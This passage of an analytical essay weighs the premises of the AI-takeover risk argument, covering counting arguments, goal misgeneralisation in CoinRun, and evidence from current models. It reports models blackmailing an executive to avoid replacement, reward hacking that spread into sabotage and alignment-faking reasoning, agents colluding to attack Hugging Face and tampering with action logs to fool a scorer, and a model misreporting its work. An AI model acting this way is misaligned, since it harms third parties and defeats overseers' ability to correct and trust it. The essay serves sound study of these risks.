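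Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. This rules out a reply that a defender might make, that networks can't represent these bad functions. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing gives 50, while ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. The bad networks were close to the good one in the space of possible parameter settings, but ordinary training still did not produce them.

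According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The results depend on how the outcomes are divided. Treating a die's six faces as equally likely gives the right odds, but treating all its possible orientations as equally likely would wrongly predict that it often comes to rest on a corner. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because so few of the possible ones work. The comparison is fair against an argument based only on numbers, because neither natural selection nor gradient descent picks at random. But natural selection favours the working proteins that evolution had to find, while people disagree about whether training that rewards an AI's good conduct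 also selects good motives.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, quoted Belrose and Pope at length in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) and argued that the counting argument provides approximately no evidence for scheming. If he is right, someone who had put the probability of scheming at 20 percent for other reasons should leave it there. Belrose and Pope go further and suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously. Refuting the counting argument does not justify a probability that low, so the figure needs independent support.

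Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a scheming model would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with pursuing misaligned goals. This is a sensible reason to lower the probability of scheming, but it is less clear that this justifies a figure as low as one in a thousand, since a language model's answer can already depend on a single word in the question.

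Belrose and Pope also reject the picture of an AI as a planning engine with a separate slot for its goal. They think that saying a system has a goal only summarises how it behaves. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They think there is no precise fact of the matter, and that a frog which behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet is aimed correctly in every sense that matters. Even if they are right about frogs, this doesn't remove the worry about AI, because premise 2 can be restated without mentioning goals, as a claim about how a system will behave in new situations. Belrose and Pope list this as an open question.

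### What the defenders say they are counting

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but preferred a looser version of the argument. In his version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that people could once have said the same about overfitting.

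That answer is weaker than the original parody. Someone who gave overfitting a 30 percent chance before the experiments was not wrong to do so just because it didn't happen. Evidence from the networks themselves lowered the probability. A similar drop for scheming would require evidence from models capable of scheming, or at least a measured tendency of training that clearly applies to them.

Another reply is that the parody counts the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, whose work helped introduce the idea of deceptive AI systems, and other defenders say they meant to count the programs or parameter settings that produce functions, not the functions themselves, which are complete lists of inputs and outputs. Simple functions have far more programs or parameter settings that produce them. In the addition example, suppose that a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, and that someone fills a much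 longer program with random bits. The chance that it begins with the addition program is 1 in 2^1,000. A program that instead stores the 992 training answers needs about 14 bits for each, or roughly 14,200 in total, so its chance is no better than about 1 in 2^14,200, whatever it does on other problems. Counting programs therefore overwhelmingly favours the prediction that the learner will generalise.

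This correction answers the parody, but it gives the defenders more to prove. They can no longer argue just from the number of bad goals, and have to show that real training gives bad goals more weight than good ones. A reader commenting later under Belrose and Pope's essay asked what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

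A reply in the same discussion seems to make the best remaining case for the defenders. A great many possible goals would each give a capable schemer a reason to produce the right answers in training. In the addition example, a memorising program needs about 14 bits for every training answer, so more data makes it steadily less likely. The parallel with overfitting fails because a schemer does not have to store the answers. It works out what the developers want, and a well-motivated model needs that ability too. More training examples of the same kind would therefore do little to favour the well-motivated model.

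But this assumes a system that can already plan and deceive. It also leaves out the extra computation needed to pursue one aim while appearing to pursue another, which could count against scheming if training favours networks that use less computation. The reply is that scheming does require extra computation but the effect may be tiny, though nobody has measured it.

Applying claims about programs to neural networks also requires an assumption that connects the two. Sterkenburg and colleagues' point about description applies to both sides, because "help people" may be a short goal in one language and a very long one in another. Neither defenders nor critics of the risk argument can simply assert that the goals they expect, bad or good, are the simpler ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument: if there are many more bad outcomes than good ones,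 a bad outcome is likely unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise. Nearly all of the disagreement is about whether training provides such a reason.

### Goals in the CoinRun game

The established finding about generalisation applies to test data from the same source as the training data. The theory assumes this explicitly, and the experiments on random labels and double descent used such data. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that good performance in training predicts good performance even on test sets that look fairly different. That extends the finding somewhat, but it doesn't show that a system will pursue the intended goal after conditions change, a question researchers have tested separately.

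In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

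The agent might have been heading for the wall that stood beside the coin in training. When the wall was made permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different wrong targets from a correct reward.

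The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

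People on both sides cite these experiments, mainly because the CoinRun failure was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages helped further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered across only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports an agent that learned the intended goal without any reward information from the new levels, although it continued learning while it played them.

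The 2 percent result gives critics of the counting argument very good evidence. A vast number of strange rules would fit those few extra levels without amounting to "get the coin", and the agent learned none of them. Even its original mistake was a simple rule that a person could have guessed in advance.

However, the researchers could fix the problem only because they knew which two things training had failed to separate and could build levels that separated them. If the relevant difference is whether an AI could defeat its developers, they can't safely train it on real situations in which it could. They can simulate such situations, but a capable enough system might recognise the simulation. A fix can also require more than a few exceptions to the pattern in training. In the maze experiments, when the researchers placed the goal randomly within a region in the corner of the maze, the agent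 still relied on location until the region was quite large.

None of these agents schemed. They had no awareness of being in training, and they failed at the first test instead of waiting for an opportunity. The results show that a correct reward and a capable learner do not guarantee the intended goal. They do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tests to separate the goals. Someone who denied that motives can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions would be contradicting measured results. The charge of ignoring the evidence therefore applies to a flat denial of premise 2, at least for small game-playing agents.

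### Evolution and gradient descent

The analogy with evolution predates these experiments, and Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of it in this context to 2016. They use it to explain why a learner might acquire a substitute goal. A substitute such as eating gives frequent feedback, whereas reproductive success becomes clear only after years. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often did better on the true objective when they learned from a substitute. On this account, substitute goals arise because they help the learner learn, and this could be as true of gradient descent as of natural selection.

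Barnett and colleagues object that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, while evolution can act only on the genome. This difference is real, but it matters only where the model makes errors on the training data. In the house-price example, the size of each adjustment is proportional to the error. Once the model has learned the bedroom rule, which fits both homes exactly, the error is zero, so gradient descent leaves the parameters and the rule's price for the loft unchanged. Similarly, gradient descent could adjust all of the CoinRun agent's parameters, but running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward on every training level.

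The critics' point is much stronger where the training data separate the two goals. Developers can decide what to add to the data and correct the network within days. Contraception arrived too recently for natural selection to adapt people to it, and the birth rate in South Korea has now fallen below one child per woman. Human desires might be rather different if people had evolved with contraception for even a few thousand years. The comparison with evolution therefore supports the warning about situations missing from training, but it is a poor guide to how well developers can shape motives in the situations they include.

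Evolution is also a single case, and people chose it after they knew how it had turned out. CoinRun is now better evidence for the narrow claim that a learner can acquire a substitute goal, because it involves a neural network and other researchers have repeated the experiment. The evolution analogy is still useful because the substitute goals persisted in a species intelligent enough to understand what had shaped it, and the game-playing agents can't provide evidence about that.

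### Which premises this reaches

Research on generalisation refutes the strongest form of premise 1, that every rule fitting the training data is equally likely to be learned. It also refutes any argument for scheming that relies only on the number of possible bad goals. It does not refute the weaker claim that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one motive, and the CoinRun results support that claim.

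This evidence weakens premise 2 but does not refute it. Networks tend to learn simple rules rather than strange ones, and a little of the right data can correct a wrong rule, so we should be less confident that a system's motives will differ from the intended ones in a way developers failed to anticipate. How much less confident is a matter of judgement. If the probability of premise 2 falls from 97.5 percent to 70 and the other premises are unchanged, the probability of the conclusion falls from about 90 percent to about 65. If premise 2 falls to 50 percent, the conclusion falls to about 46.

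These experiments hardly affect premises 3 and 4, because they did not test what a highly capable system with the wrong goal would do or whether its developers could recover from the first serious failure. The agents that ran past the coin could not resist correction, and their developers trained new ones.

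## Is the risk argument at odds with how current AI models behave?

The agents that ran past the coin had no language, so researchers had to infer their goals from where they ran. Language models provide more evidence because they answer questions about their aims, write out reasoning before they act, and now operate computers for hours or days with little supervision. Both sides of the argument cite this evidence, which includes laboratory experiments, staged dilemmas and a few real incidents.

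### Has training made models better behaved?

Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, argue that the risk argument is at odds with how current models behave. They write that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them in later versions. Millions of people now use such systems daily in situations that never appeared in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

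The essay gives no measurements, but the broad trend is hard to dispute. Part of the trend, though, comes from models becoming more capable. GPT-1 mostly continued whatever text it received, and a model can't obey an instruction it doesn't understand. The risk argument concerns models that understand what their developers want and do something else, so comparing recent, capable models is more informative.

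Two such comparisons became public within a week in September 2026, with opposite results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its limits. Six days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head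 of safety systems, said it is difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles but also to stay within its permitted scope.

Both companies were testing their own products, the press reports on Astra give no failure rates, and two models are too few to show a trend. But one regression is enough to contradict the claim that every new model is better behaved than the last. Barnett and colleagues don't rely on that claim. They describe a cycle of observing and patching, and OpenAI's response follows it. OpenAI found the problem before release and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, plans to look for the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

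A model that complies with users also does not necessarily share its developers' aims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a software agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production. Of the models tested, it helped with legitimate security work most often but refused malicious requests least often. A model can therefore become more compliant in a way its developers do not want.

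### How far corrections reach

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide measurements that Barnett and colleagues lack. Chen and colleagues set teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten targets included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator, repeating this process for up to 48 hours.

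Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 60 to 80 percent of cases closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. A claim that developers can't train misbehaviour out of current models would contradict these results.

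The reductions were partial, however. The complete set-up closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap in two sycophancy runs. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This resembles CoinRun, where the agent learned the intended goal only after the training levels separated that goal from the alternatives. Corrections seem to generalise about as far as the variety of tests used to produce them.

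Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for a slightly stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for critics who expect AI to help correct itself, although the team did not test whether such gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

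Monitors also flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, in 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). None of these was among the methods the team reported. The monitors may have missed some cheating, but Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

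Public benchmarks make it fairly clear whether a correction has worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research lacks such a check. They say that automated researchers, even without scheming, could therefore produce persuasive work containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that they had succeeded. Their argument is a forecast consistent with everything Chen and colleagues measured.

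Anthropic's overall assessment of its own models is also reassuring, though less so than it was. The Opus 5.5 card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company had used "very low" until it revised the rating after disclosures of incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out separately the several judgements that the rating combines. It considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge. It also judges that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the last two judgements without changing their forecast, because premise 4 already says that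 developers can cope while the AI is weak. Only the first concerns whether training produced the wrong motives. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including praise for Nazis and statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

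The control experiments are the most informative part. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model was therefore responding to something like what the code implied about the assistant writing it. Researchers whom the team surveyed before publication found the result very surprising.

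No developer would deliberately train a product to deceive its users about code, so this experiment was a constructed one. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used real training environments for programming, but chose ones they knew a model could cheat on, and first gave the model documents describing the cheats. Once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse in tests unrelated to that training. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12 percent of runs. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses.

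Standard training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. The correction worked in familiar conditions and failed in others, as premise 2 predicts. But the team also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated.

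These results conflict with the idea that training on a narrow task affects only that task. They also make Barnett and colleagues' slogan that "You do get what you train for" less reassuring, because the researchers got behaviors they hadn't trained for as well as the ones they had. But the results weigh somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, because the side effects had an intelligible pattern, and researchers could largely prevent them once they understood it. How much the results weigh against that view depends on whether developers can find such patterns before the side effects cause harm. In both cases, researchers found the pattern in a laboratory, after the side effects had appeared.

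### A staged blackmail and a real attack

Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model acted as an email agent and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict over the company's goals, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. With neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed him. In a more extreme scenario, many models let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

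The team built these dilemmas so that harmful conduct was almost the only way for the model to achieve its goal or avoid replacement, and they knew of no comparable case in real use. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone, but they contradict the claim that current models would never harm people to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that audits may overstate how well models behave elsewhere if models can recognise when they are being audited.

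In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

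About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 took part in the attack. According to early accounts, including one in The Decoder, the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not complete, but OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat.

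Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others assigned work, recruited volunteers and settled disputes over shared tools. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because it might help the others. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent altered some entries in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

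How common this behaviour looks depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent used the board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, which introduced errors. It did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

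The incident supports part of premise 3. Without being told to, agents with an unwanted aim sought access, information and control over records because these were useful for that aim. The incident provides much less support for scheming, since METR found no long-term plan behind the attempt to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a "major warning shot" in a post for Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, suggested a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task.

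That reading is plausible, but it doesn't remove the problem. In training, satisfying the scorer and completing the task usually go together, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. When the task is impossible, they don't, and these agents pursued the score. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, so this behavior doesn't contradict their view. But they had presented it as far removed from catastrophe, and it had now led to a break-in at another company.

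### Wrong goals or a "hot mess"?

A failing AI might be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it might be acting in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models the same task many times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

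Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. When models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their errors was incoherent. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were also more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

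Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of increasing size to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

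Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, premise 3 is less likely to be true, because it requires a system that keeps the same aim over a long sequence of actions.

However, their measure does not quite capture what premise 3 is about. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and we score those runs 1 and the rest 0. The average squared error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the incoherent share is 1 − p. A model that carried out a carefully planned fraud in 1 percent of runs would therefore count as 99 percent incoherent. Yet a model can behave inconsistently between runs and still pursue a goal coherently within one run. By the same arithmetic, a model that blackmails in 96 percent of runs is only 4 percent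 incoherent. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would also score as highly coherent, though they were reading one another's messages and so were not independent samples.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, bias would dominate as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like that case. Hägele and colleagues' results are good evidence against treating every error by a current model as a sign of a hidden goal, but weaker evidence about models that have learned to pursue a score.

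### What each side would have to deny

| Result | Setting | Claim it contradicts | How critics of the risk argument extend it | How supporters extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | Developers can't train misbehaviour out of current models | Later faults will yield to the same methods | Training improves what tests measure and may miss the rest |
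| Anthropic rates catastrophic risk as low | The developer's own assessment | Current models are likely to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards will keep pace with capability | The rating depends on models being too weak to act covertly |
| Training on bad code or cheating spread to other behaviour | Constructed, though MacDiarmid's team used real training environments | Narrow training has only narrow effects | Developers can learn the pattern and prevent it | Developers will discover some side effects too late |
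| Models blackmailed an executive | Constructed | Current models would never harm people to avoid replacement | Such dilemmas are rare in real use | Agents with more freedom will meet them more often |
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | A real attack that began in a test | Current agents can't sustain an unwanted project for days | Better tasks and rewards would prevent it | More capable agents would be harder to stop |
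| Longer reasoning made errors less consistent | Examination questions, programming and toy problems | Current models' errors mostly come from a stable wrong goal | Advanced AI will fail by accident | Developers will train agents to be coherent over long tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permitted scope more often | OpenAI's internal tests | Each new model is better behaved than the last | OpenAI caught the fault before release | Misbehaviour grew along with capability |

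Few people on either side defend the third column's claims in such strong forms. Both sides can accept every result and still disagree about the last two columns, which depend partly on whether the results carry over to far more capable systems.

However, the results do not fit both views equally well. Half an hour of training achieved more than someone should have expected if they thought developers had little control over a model's conduct. The attack on Hugging Face should have surprised anyone who expected misbehaviour to be limited to odd answers and staged dilemmas. Neither result refutes a premise, but each should somewhat change the views of readers who did not expect it.

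### "Alien" drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives", which only mostly coincide with being helpful:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die in Anthropic's staged scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made violently antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
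- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, and add that the behaviours are rare.

Neither side denies that the six cases happened, but they disagree about what explains them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the view that it is easy to make an AI nice, and the cases do count against that view. Barnett and colleagues compare it with the view that models have absorbed human motives from human writing. Here the cases do little to support alien motives over human ones, because a model with human motives could plausibly have behaved the same way in nearly all of them.

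Betley's experiment supports the human interpretation. A model trained on sabotaged code began to talk like a recognisable villain, but not when the user in the training examples had an innocent reason for wanting the code. MacDiarmid's remedy also worked by changing what cheating meant in context. Both results suggest that models organise their behaviour using concepts they learned from people.

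Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about what is inside it, since developers trained it to imitate humans and then to sound friendly. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own list, because a rant in the style of Hitler may also be imitation and is therefore weak evidence of an alien mind. The odd responses that models give to strange, specially designed inputs are better evidence, since they have no obvious human counterpart. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect future systems to face inputs chosen by an adversary. That seems too confident, because people already plant malicious instructions in material that agents read, and resisting such instructions was one of the ten targets in Chen and colleagues' study.

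Whether behaviour looks human also depends on how detailed the description is. People cheat on tests, but a person facing an impossible exam would rarely break into another company to learn how the marking worked, and hundreds of people would hardly ever do so together within a day. Each act in the Hugging Face attack had a human precedent, but the priorities and the near-unanimity were much less familiar.

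That unanimity bears on Barnett and colleagues' argument that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should accept morally similar superintelligent AIs. They point out that most people are not wildly antisemitic and neither are most chatbots. But people have different faults and can restrain one another, whereas copies of one model share the same weaknesses and may all fail in the same situation. A commenter on their essay objected that a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because other people don't share all of that person's preferences.

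Premise 2 requires only that a system's motives differ from the ones its developers intended, and a human motive such as winning at any cost would be enough. If Barnett and colleagues are right about human drives, the premise still holds, but developers are in a better position. They have long experience of fraud, flattery and cheating, and can write tests for them in advance, which would be hard to do for a preference that no human has ever had. This lowers the chance that a dangerous motive goes unnoticed, and so makes it harder to justify confidence above 90 percent in the whole argument.

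## Do theorems about learning and computation rule out the feared systems?

A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, whereas experimental results on current models may not apply to future ones. Critics have cited theorems about learning and computation against the idea of superintelligence, and supporters have cited one about power-seeking in its favour. Most of the argument has been about whether real systems meet the theorems' assumptions.

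### No free lunch

Suppose a learner knows whether each of eight flats is cheap or expensive and must predict the same for two more. Those two could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both flats in one case, one flat in two cases, and neither in one case, for an average of 50 percent. If all four cases are equally likely, studying the first eight flats does not help.

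David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996, showing that all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. In 1997, he and William Macready proved a similar result for algorithms that search for the best of many options. Researchers call these the no free lunch theorems, because an algorithm that beats chance on some problems has to do worse than chance on others.

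François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, cited the theorem in a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI would design better AIs until they far surpassed people. He reasoned that since no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, general intelligence does not exist, and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. He concluded that an AI could not become better at solving problems in general.

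Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem averages over all possible problems, while the real world is full of regularities. His example was a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), by a rule that goes back to Bayes and Laplace. After 1,000 heads and no tails, that is 99.9 percent. Someone who assumed, as the no free lunch theorems do, that every sequence of tosses is equally likely would still say 50 percent, because 1,000 heads and then a tail would be exactly as likely as 1,001 heads.

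A method also gives up less performance by being general than the theorem's name suggests. For a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, the best rule is to always give heads a probability of 73 percent. Laplace's rule does nearly as well after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. People are more general still, since they would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky points out that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither evolved there.

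This reply seems decisive. If the theorem ruled out an AI that was generally better than people at solving problems, it would also rule out people being generally better than octopuses. Chollet's conclusion would follow only if the problems an AI meets were a fair sample of all possible problems, which nobody believes. The simplest counting argument for scheming fails for the same reason.

Chollet also made arguments that do not depend on the theorem. For example, he wrote that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence, which suggests that much of it comes from outside the brain. Yudkowsky answered with AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far better at Go than any person after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so only experiments can show how many other skills an AI could learn this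 way.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

A more recent argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem of 100 bits would take a million steps if the work grew as the cube of the size, but about 10³⁰ steps if the work doubled with every extra bit. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need some 40,000 years to complete 10³⁰ steps.

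In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her data pair situations with behaviours that people might show in them. She has to find a program, below some maximum length, that behaves as a person might in new situations slightly more often than chance. If people might respond to a situation in 20 of 100 possible ways, chance is 20 percent. She doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

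The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. They are promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

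Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, a perfect program almost certainly does not exist. Her method would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

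Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof applies it to Perfect-vs-Chance data, which can come from any source that an efficient program could imitate. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on those other sources, in which case there is no contradiction. The appendix to the original proof assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", which is a much stronger ability than the one the article is about.

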